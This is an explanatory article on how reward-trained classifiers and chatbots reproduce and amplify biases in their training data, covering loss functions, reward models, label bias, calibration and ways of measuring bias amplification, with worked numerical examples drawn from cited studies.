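# How reward-trained AI systems reproduce and amplify bias in their training data

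## How classifiers and chatbots are trained, and what bias means

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program's behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Such a program is biased when its outputs differ systematically with a feature that should not matter for the task, such as a person's sex or race. Often the bias was already in the examples, and sometimes the outputs are more skewed than the examples were.

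A classifier assigns each case to a category, such as "suitable" or "high risk", or gives it a score. A chatbot writes text, and its developers train it partly on people's judgements of which replies are better. Training either system means adjusting the program until some number improves, so the system's behaviour depends heavily on how that number is calculated.

### Classifiers

A company that wants software to sort job applications might gather 10,000 old ones, each with a manager's decision on whether to invite the applicant to interview. This decision is the label, which the model learns to predict. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in an application and outputs a probability, p, that the label is "invited".

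At first the parameters are random, so the probabilities are useless. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The usual loss for one application is −ln p if the manager invited the applicant and −ln(1 − p) if not. This makes the loss large when the model is confident and wrong. If p is 0.9, for example, the loss is 0.11 when the label is "invited" and 2.30 when it is "not invited". The training program averages the loss over a batch of applications, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would lower that average, adjusts all the parameters slightly in the directions that lower it, and repeats the process with another batch. When the average stops falling, the company picks a cut-off, such as p above 0.5, and runs the model on new applicants.

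The labels in this example record managers' decisions. The company would rather know who would do the job well, but it has no record of job performance for the people it turned away. A label that stands in for the real aim is called a proxy target, and classifiers that deal with people very often have one. The loss is calculated only from predictions and labels, so it doesn't measure the gap between the label and the real aim.

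### Chatbots

A chatbot begins as a language model, which is trained on a vast body of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next word or piece of a word. The loss is again −ln p, and the label is the word that actually came next, so nobody has to write labels by hand. The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at answering questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with only this training, was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

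That further training starts with worked examples of questions and good answers, under the same loss. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe ChatGPT largely followed, needed only about 10,000 of them. The model as it stands at this point, before anyone's preferences come in, is the base model. (Lambert and many others keep that name for the earlier stage, before the worked examples.)

Next, preference training teaches the model to give replies that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the standard method to work from 2017 and breaks it into three steps: collect feedback, fit a reward model to it, and optimise the language model against the reward model.

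The feedback usually consists of comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better one, which may still be wrong. Some early projects also asked raters to mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the training used only which reply they preferred. Developers now use other language models, which are far cheaper than people, for much of this rating, but they still use human raters too.

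The reward model learns to predict these choices. It is usually a language model with its output changed, so that it reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the reward r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns two rewards into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If reply A has a reward of 2 and reply B a reward of 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice, which is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. *HPS* (2025), a paper on preference training, therefore treats fitting a reward model as a classification problem, where the label is which reply won. What is true of classifiers in general also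 applies to this part of a chatbot's training.

The formula also gives each reply a single score, whoever is judging. A 73% win rate for A over B could mean that every rater sometimes picks A and sometimes B, or that 73% of raters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that when raters have different preferences, comparisons between pairs of replies do not contain enough information to tell the groups apart. The consistent preferences of a minority can therefore look just like noise in the ratings.

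In the last step the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If this went on unchecked, the model could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), which charges the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. Training then makes this quantity as large as possible:

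average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ base model)

The KL term is the average, over replies that the new model writes, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the base model's probability. It is zero when the two models agree. β is the optimisation strength: the larger it is, the cheaper it becomes to leave the base model behind. (Lambert, like Raheja and Pochhi, writes β for the weight of the penalty itself, which is the inverse.)

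Suppose the base model gives replies A and B half the time each. Moving to 90% A and 10% B raises the average reward from 1.5 to 1.9, a gain of 0.4, and the KL term for that move is 0.37. At β = 1 the penalty cancels nearly all of the gain, while at β = 4 it takes away only 0.09. According to Lambert, most RLHF in 2026 still includes such a penalty, but several developers have dropped it when training models to reason through problems whose answers a program can check.

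Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler way to pursue the same trade-off between reward and KL penalty. It trains the language model directly on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model. Training makes the chosen reply more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the base model.

In best-of-N, the language model writes N replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This does not change the language model itself. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

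### Three senses of "bias"

In statistics, bias is the systematic part of an error. A scale that always reads a kilo too heavy is biased, while one whose readings scatter evenly around the true weight is only noisy. Lambert uses the word in this sense when he gives the rule of thumb that human comparisons in preference data are "high-noise and low-bias" and comparisons by AI models are low-noise and high-bias. He is not claiming that human raters are free of prejudice.

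Newspapers and courts mostly use "bias" in another sense, to mean a skew between groups of people. A system can have one kind of bias without the other. Suppose the managers in the hiring example invited men more readily than equally good women. A classifier that predicted their decisions perfectly would make no errors when measured against its labels, but it would still favour men. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) therefore separates the two, reserving "social bias" for decisions that treat groups inconsistently and using "statistical" bias for faults in the data, such as wrong labels and bad measurements.

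The third sense, common in work on chatbots, is a preference for an irrelevant feature of a reply. Length is the standard example; Lambert also lists formatting, flattery and the first few words. If raters pick the longer of two equally good replies 60 times in 100, the reward model that best fits their choices gives the longer one about 0.4 more reward. This kind of bias need not involve a social group, but the arithmetic is the same when raters prefer replies that assume a surgeon is a man.

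From here on, "bias" without a qualifier means a systematic difference in a system's outputs tied to a feature that should not matter for the task. This definition covers both the second and third senses. People have to judge which features should matter for each task. Sex, for example, is relevant when a program assesses a patient's risk of breast cancer, but not when it ranks applicants for an accounting job.

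### Where a skew in the data comes from

In a collection of photographs, 66% of the people cooking might be women for several reasons. Perhaps women do 66% of the cooking in the places photographed. Perhaps they do half of it, but the collection draws on websites that show women in kitchens more often than men. Or perhaps the people who labelled the photographs tended to write "woman" when they saw a blurred figure at a stove.

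*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) discusses a distinction by Mitchell and colleagues between "statistical bias", a gap between the world as it is and the world according to the data, and "societal bias", a gap between the world as it should be and the world as it is. The website and the careless labeller are examples of statistical bias, while an accurate record of an unjust division of housework would be an example of societal bias. The paper adds that defining societal bias requires a moral theory, because describing the world can't settle how it should be.

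Preference data have the same mixed origins. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI selected raters for its early comparisons partly for their agreement with its own researchers, and reported that roughly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. A tendency to favor one kind of reply in such comparisons might reflect the quality of the reply, the choice of raters, or a prejudice that many people share.

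A model cannot distinguish these cases, because the loss depends only on the examples and their labels. If three different histories produce the same file of photographs, training on that file gives the same model each time, apart from random variation. Someone who knows how the file came about may have good reason to treat the three cases differently, but that knowledge has to come from outside the file.

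### Reproduction, amplification and dampening

The 66% figure comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which trained a classifier on web photographs to name the activity in a picture and the people and objects involved. In the training pictures of cooking, 66% showed a woman as the cook. When the classifier labelled new pictures, it labelled the cook as a woman in 84% of cooking scenes.

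If the figure had stayed at 66%, that would have been bias reproduction, where the outputs are as skewed as the training data. The rise to 84% is bias amplification, where the outputs are more skewed than the data. Researchers typically average this increase over many activities. A figure of 55% would have been dampening, where the outputs are still skewed, but less than the data.

All three terms describe how outputs compare with the training data, not whether they are correct. A system that reproduces its data may be repeating a prejudice, and one that dampens a pattern may be getting the facts wrong. In the cooking example, the outputs can at least be checked against the facts, because each picture shows a particular person. If 66 of 100 new pictures of cooks show women and the classifier labels 84 as women, it has mislabeled at least 18 men. If it labels 55 as women, it has mislabeled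 at least 11 women.

A chatbot, by contrast, can be biased without making a mistake in any single output. If it writes 100 short stories about a cook, it may make 84 of the cooks women, and readers can detect the skew only by counting across the stories.

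## Why an accurate classifier repeats the bias in its data

In the hiring example, a model that perfectly copies prejudiced managers is both accurate and biased. The prejudice is one of the patterns in the labels, so a model that leaves it out predicts the labels less well. An accurate model's bias therefore depends on the data it was trained on.

### How bias enters the data

Bias can get into a data set through any of these:

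- Who is in the sample. A company trains a speech recogniser on recordings of its own staff, few of whom are over 60.
- Which proxy target stands in for the real aim. A school wants to find pupils who need extra help, and uses records of whose parents asked for it.
- Who assigns the labels. Raters sort comments into rude and polite, and more often mark a comment as rude if it is in a dialect they don't speak.
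- Whose past decisions the model copies. A bank trains a model on the choices of loan officers who distrusted applicants from one side of town.

Collecting more data can fix a sampling problem but may do nothing about other sources of bias. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with an invented story about two colleagues. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. The other has a model, trained on human ratings of job candidates, that predicts suitability and rates women lower. He also collects many more examples of women, but the model still rates them lower because the new human ratings have the same skew as the old ones.

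Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared underrepresentation and label bias by experiment. They damaged the training portion of seven standard data sets in a controlled way and tested the resulting classifiers on undamaged data. Their main measure was the gap between groups in the true positive rate, the share of people with a positive label whom the classifier correctly identifies. In a set of US census records, where a positive label means an income above $50,000, the gap between men and women was 0.08 before any damage. Removing every woman from the training data raised it to 0.21. Keeping the women but switching a fifth of their positive labels to negative also raised it to 0.21, and switching all of them raised it to 0.55.

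Ceccon and colleagues made eight comparisons, using the census data twice, once for sex and once for marital status. Leaving out the disadvantaged group significantly widened the gap in only two of them, while switching all the group's positive labels to negative did so in six. They add that when a fifth of a group's positive labels are wrong, it may be better to omit the group, but in most of their data sets the difference was well within the noise.

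Sampling probably mattered so little here because the same features predicted the outcome in much the same way for both groups. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers may need to collect extra data on a group that has its own statistical patterns. People with an unfamiliar accent would be one such group.

### The score with the lowest loss

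Take all the applicants who share a particular set of features, and suppose that past managers accepted a fraction q of them. If a model gives each of them the score p, its average loss on them is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). It is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the loss is lowest when p equals q. For example, if managers accepted 80% of such applicants, the loss is 0.526 at a score of 0.7, 0.500 at 0.8 and 0.545 at 0.9. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training therefore brings each score close to the frequency of the label among people with those features, so the scores reproduce any effect that prejudice had on the labels.

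Now suppose there are two groups, A and B, each with 500 applicants, and all 1,000 of them are able to do the job. Past managers accepted every member of group A but only 80% of group B. The applications are otherwise alike, so nothing except the group helps to predict the managers' decisions. Here are three possible predictors:

| Predictor | Score for A | Score for B | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
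| Uses the group | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.250 |
| Treats the groups alike | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| Scores everyone as almost certainly able | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.470 |

The predictor that uses the group has a loss of 0 on group A and 0.500 on group B, for an average of 0.250, the lowest possible with these data. If both groups must have the same score, the best choice is 0.9, because managers accepted 900 of the 1,000. But that raises the loss on A to 0.105 and the loss on B to 0.545. Giving both groups the same score therefore raises the average loss by 0.075, so training moves the model away from doing so.

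The predictor whose scores are closest to these applicants' true ability has the highest loss. Each of the 100 able applicants whom the managers rejected adds 4.61 to its total loss, and the loss would be infinite if it gave everyone a score of exactly 1.0.

The cost of equal treatment comes entirely from the labels. If managers had accepted 90% of each group, knowing the group would not lower the loss, and the best predictor would score everyone 0.9. (These are only scores. A company that turns them into decisions with a cut-off can widen the difference further.)

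*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) describes such situations formally. It assumes that a true, unbiased set of labels exists, and that someone who may be biased but otherwise means to be accurate has altered it. The managers fit this description, since they were right about 900 applicants out of 1,000. But the file of decisions does not show which 100 they got wrong, just as the file of cooking photographs did not show how its skew arose.

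### Deleting the group column

Removing each applicant's group from the data works in the example, because nothing else separates A from B, and everyone gets 0.9. But real applications include names, schools, addresses and hobbies. Suppose that 90% of group A and 10% of group B mention a certain sport, which has nothing to do with the job. Of the 500 people who mention it, 450 belong to A and 50 to B, and managers accepted 490 of them. Of the 500 who don't, managers accepted 410.

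The best predictor without the group column now gives 0.98 to people who mention the sport and 0.82 to people who don't. Average scores are 0.964 in group A and 0.836 in group B, so 64% of the original gap remains. The loss is 0.285, much lower than the 0.325 from equal treatment. A single feature was enough to preserve this much of the gap, and a model with dozens of features can usually infer the group more reliably.

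Ceccon and colleagues measured how reliably the other features reveal a person's group by training a second classifier to predict the group from them. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The AUC was 0.93 for sex and 0.99 for marital status in the census data, and above 0.99 for sex in a collection of chest X-rays. None of the classifiers in their label-switching experiments had the group as an input, so the rise from 0.08 to 0.21 occurred without it.

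When they also removed the features most closely correlated with the group, one at a time, the switched labels did less harm. In the two data sets where other features revealed the group least (AUC below 0.7), even switching every positive label had no significant effect on the gap. Part of the reason is that the classifiers then missed more positive cases in both groups. A model that can't tell the groups apart spreads the effect of the prejudice over everyone, as when group A's score falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

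Deleting features can narrow a gap between groups if enough are removed, but it is hard to know how many to remove. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023) found that removing sex and race did not make models fairer. Also removing the features highly correlated with them still left some discrimination, which the paper attributes to features related to sex or race in non-linear ways. It also made all the classifiers less accurate.

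The case for removing particular features is stronger when someone understands how the labels were produced. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) considers a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. If two people have identical arrest records but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record there. If the area itself has little effect on behaviour, that person will probably also offend less in future. But heavy policing makes another arrest more likely, so including neighbourhood as a feature will improve the model's predictions of arrests while making its predictions of offending worse.

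They prove a general version of this. Under a linearity condition, leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, with the other features held fixed, that feature correlates with the recorded label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. They also tested the idea on synthetic health records that mimic those of real patients, using two models that predicted future medical costs. One used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details such as race. The smaller model identified more patients with at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients, regardless of how many places the care programme had. But applying the rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome, or at least a defensible guess about it, which developers with a proxy target usually lack.

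### Calibration within groups

Ordinary training can provide one kind of fairness. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that minimising the average loss, with no fairness term, gives calibration within groups under certain conditions. This means that among the members of any one group who receive a score of 0.8, about 80% have the positive label, and likewise for every other score.

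The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the actual frequency of the label among people with the same score and group. Liu and colleagues show that

calibration gap ≤ 4 × √((L − L\*) / κ)

Here L is the model's expected loss, L\* is the expected loss of the best predictor that sees all the features and the group, and κ is a constant that depends on the type of loss (1 for squared error). If a model's squared error is within 0.0001 of the best possible, its calibration gap is at most 0.04. For a single group, the bound is 2 × √((L − L\*) / (κ × the group's share of the population)). With the same excess loss, this bound is 0.028 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.2 for one that makes up 1%. The bound is much looser for small minorities because errors about them hardly affect the average loss.

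In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues predicted which of 48,842 people in the census data earned more than $50,000. They sorted people into ten bands by score and compared the actual share of high earners across groups in each band. Men and women in the same band had similar shares, as did people of different races. Dropping sex and race from the inputs made calibration only slightly worse, and the groups' confidence intervals still overlapped in every band. Groups can differ modestly even when their intervals overlap, but the pattern also held roughly for groups defined by age, education and working hours.

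The theorem is useful only when L is close to L\*. Liu and colleagues say this requires a flexible enough model, enough training examples, and other features that roughly reveal the group. The leakage that makes the group hard to hide therefore also keeps the scores calibrated when the group column is missing.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give an example where a model's inputs reveal too little about race. They used a US health survey to train a model that estimates the risk of diabetes from age and body mass index. Among Asian patients with an estimated risk of 1.15%, the actual rate was close to 2%. If doctors screened everyone with an estimate above 1.5%, they would miss nearly 14% of Asian patients even though those patients could expect to benefit, and would screen about 9% of white patients even though the costs would outweigh the benefits. Adding race to the model removed these errors.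 The labels included blood tests, so the groups really did differ in their rates of illness, and leaving race out hurt people in both groups.

But calibration only compares scores with labels. In the able-applicants example, the predictor that gives 1.0 to group A and 0.8 to group B is perfectly calibrated, because managers accepted those proportions of each group. The predictor that gives everyone 0.9 is miscalibrated by 0.1 in each group. An auditor who checked only calibration would pass the first predictor, which repeats the managers' prejudice, and fail the second, which treats the groups equally.

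Liu and colleagues also proved that low loss conflicts with two other standards of fairness. Independence requires every group to have the same average score. Separation requires this only among people with the same label. If positive labels are more common in one group than another, a predictor with close to the lowest possible loss must violate independence. It must also violate separation, unless the features and group predict the labels perfectly. The example violates separation because the 400 members of B whom managers accepted score 0.8, while accepted members of A score 1.0.

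The violation of separation is at least C × Q, minus an amount that shrinks as the loss approaches its minimum. Q is the average distance between each group's rate of positive labels and the overall rate, which is 0.1 in the example. C is the share of the variation in labels that the features and the group do not explain, here 0.89. C × Q is therefore 0.089, and collecting more applications of the same kind would not lower it. In the census experiment, a measure closely related to the calibration gap shrank as the training set grew, but the violation of separation did not. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a suitable standard only where people would already expect ordinary training, with enough data, to be fair.

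*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) extends the positive result to many overlapping groups at once, provided that a small neural network could define each group and a larger one makes the predictions. However, *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) argues that the proof gives no practical method, because it assumes perfect optimisation over a set of networks too large to search.

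### Whether better accuracy removes bias

Someone might object that all this bias is just inaccuracy. If the model gives low scores to able members of group B, it is wrong about them, and a more accurate model would score them correctly.

This is a good argument when the test labels are sound. More pictures of women reduced the smile detector's mistakes because a picture shows whether a person is smiling. The labels don't have to be perfect. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the recorded label is the true outcome plus noise unrelated to any of the features, then extra information that helps predict the label also helps predict the truth. If the managers had rejected 10% of able applicants at random, the best scores would have been 0.9 for both groups. Problems arise when the frequency or direction of the errors depends on the group. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*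 (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) calls this "label bias" and distinguishes it from noise.

Accurate labels can still mislead if past prejudice determined who has a label. Suppose an employer trains a model on accurate records of how well its staff perform. In each group, half the applicants make a good impression at interview, and 90% of these would do well in the job, compared with 50% of the rest. The employer doesn't record impressions. It hires every applicant from group A, but only those who made a good impression from group B. Among the staff, 70% of A and 90% of B do well, so the model gives B the higher score, even though 70% of applicants in both groups would do well.

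Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that a model trained on accurate outcomes favours a group more the more prejudiced past decision-makers were against it, provided that they held the group to a different standard and relied partly on information missing from the data. They call this "bias reversal". They tested it on records of New York police stops, removing some searches to imitate officers with different degrees of bias. As the simulated bias against African Americans grew, a model that predicted whether a search found contraband placed fewer of them in the half it rated riskier. A model that predicted the officers' decision to search placed more of them there, as did one whose labels treated everyone not searched as carrying nothing. "Bias in, bias out" therefore holds for models that copy past decisions, but not as a general rule.

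A classifier can score as accurate and still be biased when the test labels share the prejudice in the training labels, as they often do. Developers usually measure accuracy on data they set aside from the same dataset before training, so whoever skewed the training labels also skewed the test labels. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) therefore describes accuracy as "label alignment".

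In the able-applicants example, which predictor is most accurate depends on whether it is measured against the managers' decisions or actual ability. Against the managers' decisions, the predictor that uses the group has a loss of 0.250 and the one that treats everyone alike has a loss of 0.325. Against actual ability, which all 1,000 applicants have, equal treatment is slightly more accurate, with a loss of 0.105 compared with 0.112. Scoring everyone 0.99 is the least accurate against the managers' decisions but the most accurate against ability, with a loss of 0.010. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the related point that some of the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy disappears once people recognise that the labels are biased.

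Few datasets have both flawed labels and better ones for the same people, but the diabetes survey does. It records whether a doctor had ever diagnosed each person with diabetes and includes a blood test for everyone. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model on the doctors' diagnoses alone, this time with race among the inputs. Compared with the label that included the blood tests, the model's scores were too low for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. One likely reason is that some of these patients see doctors less often, so more of their diabetes goes undiagnosed. A developer who had only the diagnoses could find the model well calibrated and not notice that its scores were too low.

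Flawed test labels can also exaggerate a bias. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) uses 1,506 breast scans on which both expert radiologists and a computer program had outlined the tumours. It scores a model's outlines from 0 to 1 by how far they overlap with the reference outlines. The model scored 0.040 lower on patients aged 40 or under than on the oldest group when the experts' outlines were the reference. The gap was 0.056 when the program's outlines were used instead, which is 40% too large.

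They then trained a model on the program's outlines. Its gap was 0.066, 66% wider than that of the model trained on the experts' outlines. But bad labels did not cause all of the disparity. Even the model trained on expert outlines did worse on younger patients, whose tumours were larger and more varied, and giving each age group the same mix of easy and hard cases barely changed this.

Test labels from another model can also make a classifier look better overall than it is. In *False Confidence* (2026), a model's outlines of bones in 76 neck images scored 0.897 against experts' labels and 0.973 against a second model's labels. The two models had learned partly from the same examples and made some of the same mistakes, which counted as correct when the outlines were compared with the second model's labels.

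## When a classifier's outputs are more biased than its data

The cooking classifier labelled 84% of cooks as women, although women made up 66% of the cooks in its training pictures. If training brings a model's scores close to the frequencies in the labels, the model should reproduce the bias in its data without amplifying it. Several things can cause amplification, and most of them can also make outputs less biased than the data. The simplest cause arises after training, when someone turns the scores into decisions.

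### Turning scores into decisions

The best predictor in the able-applicants example scored everyone in group A 1.0 and everyone in group B 0.8, matching the rates at which past managers accepted them. If the company accepts only applicants who score above 0.85, it takes all of group A and nobody from group B. The gap in acceptance rates grows from 20 percentage points in the data to 100 in the decisions. With the same model and scores but a cut-off of 0.5, the company would accept everyone and the gap would disappear.

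A classifier that must pick the most likely answer can amplify the bias in its data. Suppose 66 of every 100 cooks are women, and that in half the pictures the cook is too blurred to make out. The classifier gets the 50 clear pictures right and labels 33 of those cooks as women. For the blurred ones, its best guess is always "woman", which is right 66% of the time, so it labels 83 of the 100 cooks as women. Labeling a random 66% of the blurred cooks as women would bring the total back to 66, but only about 55% of the labels on blurred pictures would then be right (0.66² + 0.34²). A developer who wants as many correct labels as possible will therefore prefer the classifier that amplifies the bias.

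In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) calculated the size of this effect for two classes whose features follow bell curves with the same spread. They compared how often the most accurate possible classifier predicts the more common class with how often that class occurs. If the more common class makes up 75% of cases and the averages of the two classes are three standard deviations apart, their formula shows the classifier predicting that class 76% of the time. This rises to 79% at two standard deviations, 89% at one, and 99% at half a standard deviation. The less informative the features are, the more often the classifier predicts the more common class, and any correction makes it less accurate. The effect disappears if the classes are equally common. The formula also worked reasonably well on real data. In a diabetes data set where 66% of cases had the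 more common label, a simple classifier gave that label to about 74%.

This calculation has no groups, but they are easy to add. Suppose 75% of group A and 25% of group B have a positive label, the classifier can tell which group a person belongs to, and the other features separate the classes by only half a standard deviation. The classifier will then give the positive label to about 99% of A and 1% of B.

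### How to measure amplification

For each activity, Zhao and colleagues identified the gender that made up more than half of the people shown doing it in the training pictures. They subtracted that gender's share in the training pictures from its share in the classifier's predictions, then averaged the differences over all 212 activities, which gave an increase of 0.050, or five percentage points. In a second collection, with 66 kinds of object such as forks and keyboards, the average increase was 0.036.

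Strong skews tended to grow more. When one gender accounted for over 70% of the training examples of an activity or object, the skew grew by an average of 0.072 for activities and 0.081 for objects. But amplification varied a lot. Only 46% of activities and 66% of objects showed any, while the share of men among people serving fell from 40% to 12%.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several faults in this measure. One is that it can give the wrong result when the groups differ in size. The object collection has about 2.5 times as many men as women, and men appear in 56% of the pictures with an oven, so the measure treats ovens as skewed towards men. But men appear in about 71% of all the pictures, so a picture with an oven is less likely than average to show a man. When the classifier exaggerated this association by pairing even fewer men with ovens,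 the measure fell by 0.10, as if the classifier had reduced the bias.

The measure can also give very different scores to equally bad errors. For example, suppose groups A and B each have 50 people, with 40 painters in A and 10 in B. One model's only mistakes come from labelling nobody in B as a painter, and another's come from labelling everybody in A as one. Each model makes ten mistakes that exaggerate the same association, but the first scores 0.2 and the second 0.033.

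Finally, the measure can't show which prediction was wrong when a model predicts both a person's gender and the objects around them. Men appeared in 70% of the training pictures with keyboards, but the model predicted a man in 83% of the pictures where it predicted a keyboard. It may have predicted keyboards that weren't there because the pictures showed men, or labeled women as men because the pictures showed keyboards.

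Wang and Russakovsky's replacement keeps these two directions apart. To measure how far a person's group distorts the predicted label:

1. For each pair of a group and a label, check whether they occur together more often than chance would produce, so that P(group and label) > P(group) × P(label).
2. Subtract the actual rate of the label in that group from the predicted rate: Δ = P(predicted label | group) − P(label | group).
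3. Keep Δ as it is if the pair occurs together more often than chance, and reverse its sign if not.
4. Average the results over all the pairs.

A positive result means amplification and a negative one means dampening. In the applicants example, group A is accepted more often than chance would predict and group B less often, so the sign of Δ is reversed for B. With the cut-off at 0.85, Δ is 0 for A and −0.8 for B, which becomes 0.8 when reversed, so the average is 0.4. With the cut-off at 0.5, Δ is 0 for A and 0.2 for B, which becomes −0.2, so the average is −0.1. Both painter models score 0.1.

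To measure distortion in the other direction, step 2 uses the group's predicted and actual shares among cases with the label. Wang and Russakovsky applied both versions to the keyboards. In pictures that really contained a keyboard, the model labelled 78% of the people as men, when 70% were. It found keyboards in 0.20% of the pictures of men, when 0.32% contained one. So the model was using keyboards to guess gender.

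They then tested what happens when gender is harder to see by training models on pictures with the people partly or fully masked. Amplification in the gender predictions rose from 0.027 with no masks to 0.043 with partial masks and 0.049 with full ones, while the effect of gender on the predicted objects went from roughly zero to slightly negative. The difference between partial and full masks was within the noise. We would expect this from the example of the blurred cooks, since a model that can't see the person guesses their gender from the surroundings, such as a kitchen.

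Wang and Russakovsky also found that much of the original amplification depended on the cut-off for gender. The object model had labelled the person as a man in 75.6% of pictures, when the true figure was 71.2%. They moved the cut-off until the predicted and true shares matched on a separate set of pictures. Average amplification on the test pictures, by Zhao and colleagues' measure, fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate correction had reduced it to 0.021.

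When a label is yes or no, a group's predicted rate of yeses equals its actual rate, plus the share of the group wrongly given a yes, minus the share wrongly given a no. A classifier therefore amplifies the gap between two groups only if its errors, on balance, favour the group with the higher actual rate. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) applies this to programs that mark the work of English language learners. The gap between learners and other pupils grows when the program gives undeserved high marks mostly to the others and undeserved low marks mostly to learners. According to the paper, this pattern is likely when the training data contains few learners, because errors about a small group add little to the average loss.

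A model that makes no errors can't amplify bias, so removing amplification need not conflict with accuracy, which is unusual for a kind of unfairness. But the measure of amplification takes the labels as correct, which limits what it can detect. Wang and Russakovsky applied it to COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and found almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off. Yet at every realistic cut-off, the program wrongly labelled people as high risk much more often in one racial group than in another. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* gives a different account of what to expect from such models.

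That paper, from 2026, argues that most decision-making models that learn from a biased outcome, such as arrests, should end up more biased than their training data. Its intuitive explanation is that the model learns to treat traits correlated with being Black as signs of risk. This explains why a model repeats the bias in arrest records, but amplifying that bias requires something else, such as a cut-off or weak features.

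The choice of baseline also affects measured amplification, especially when there is no correct answer. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. For the same outputs, amplification was 0.137 compared with an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 compared with English Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training data, and −0.125 compared with US employment figures. Only the Wikipedia figure comes close to measuring amplification relative to the training data.

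Researchers have since proposed measures for other cases. *DPA* (2024) argues that no earlier measure could both separate the two directions and distinguish amplification from dampening when the data set is balanced. For image captions, *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) reports that an existing measure gave inconsistent results depending on which program converted the sentences into numbers. Chance also affects all of these measures. Wang and Russakovsky found that amplification often changed substantially when they retrained the same model from a different random start, though its accuracy barely changed. Of 48 fairness papers they surveyed, 25 gave results without error bars.

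### When the group is easier to recognise than the answer

It is hard to isolate a cause using real photographs, because researchers can't control how strongly gender is associated with cooking or how visible gender is. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) therefore created artificial groups in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They took standard collections of small pictures and labeled half of the object types "positive" and the rest "negative". They then inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative, so that inverted pictures formed one group and normal pictures the other, and trained models to tell positive from negative. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones, which made inversion a useful but unreliable clue to the label. They repeated each experiment at least 20 times and used Wang and Russakovsky's measure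 of how far the group distorts the label.

When inversion carried no information, there was no bias to amplify. As the association grew stronger, amplification generally increased, until the association was nearly perfect and left little room for more. On the harder pictures, a perfect association led to slight dampening. Hall and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes failed to detect that a picture was inverted, and so could not fully reproduce the association.

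Bias amplification was lowest at intermediate model sizes and rose for smaller and larger models. The same pattern appeared when varying the number of layers, the width of the layers or the penalty on large parameters. The proposed explanation is that a small model can't learn to recognise many kinds of objects, so it relies on inversion, which is easy to spot. A large model can recognise both the objects and inversion, and uses inversion to become more confident in its answers, which lowers the training loss. The penalty that gave the least amplification was nearly three times as strong as the one that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may end up with more bias than necessary.

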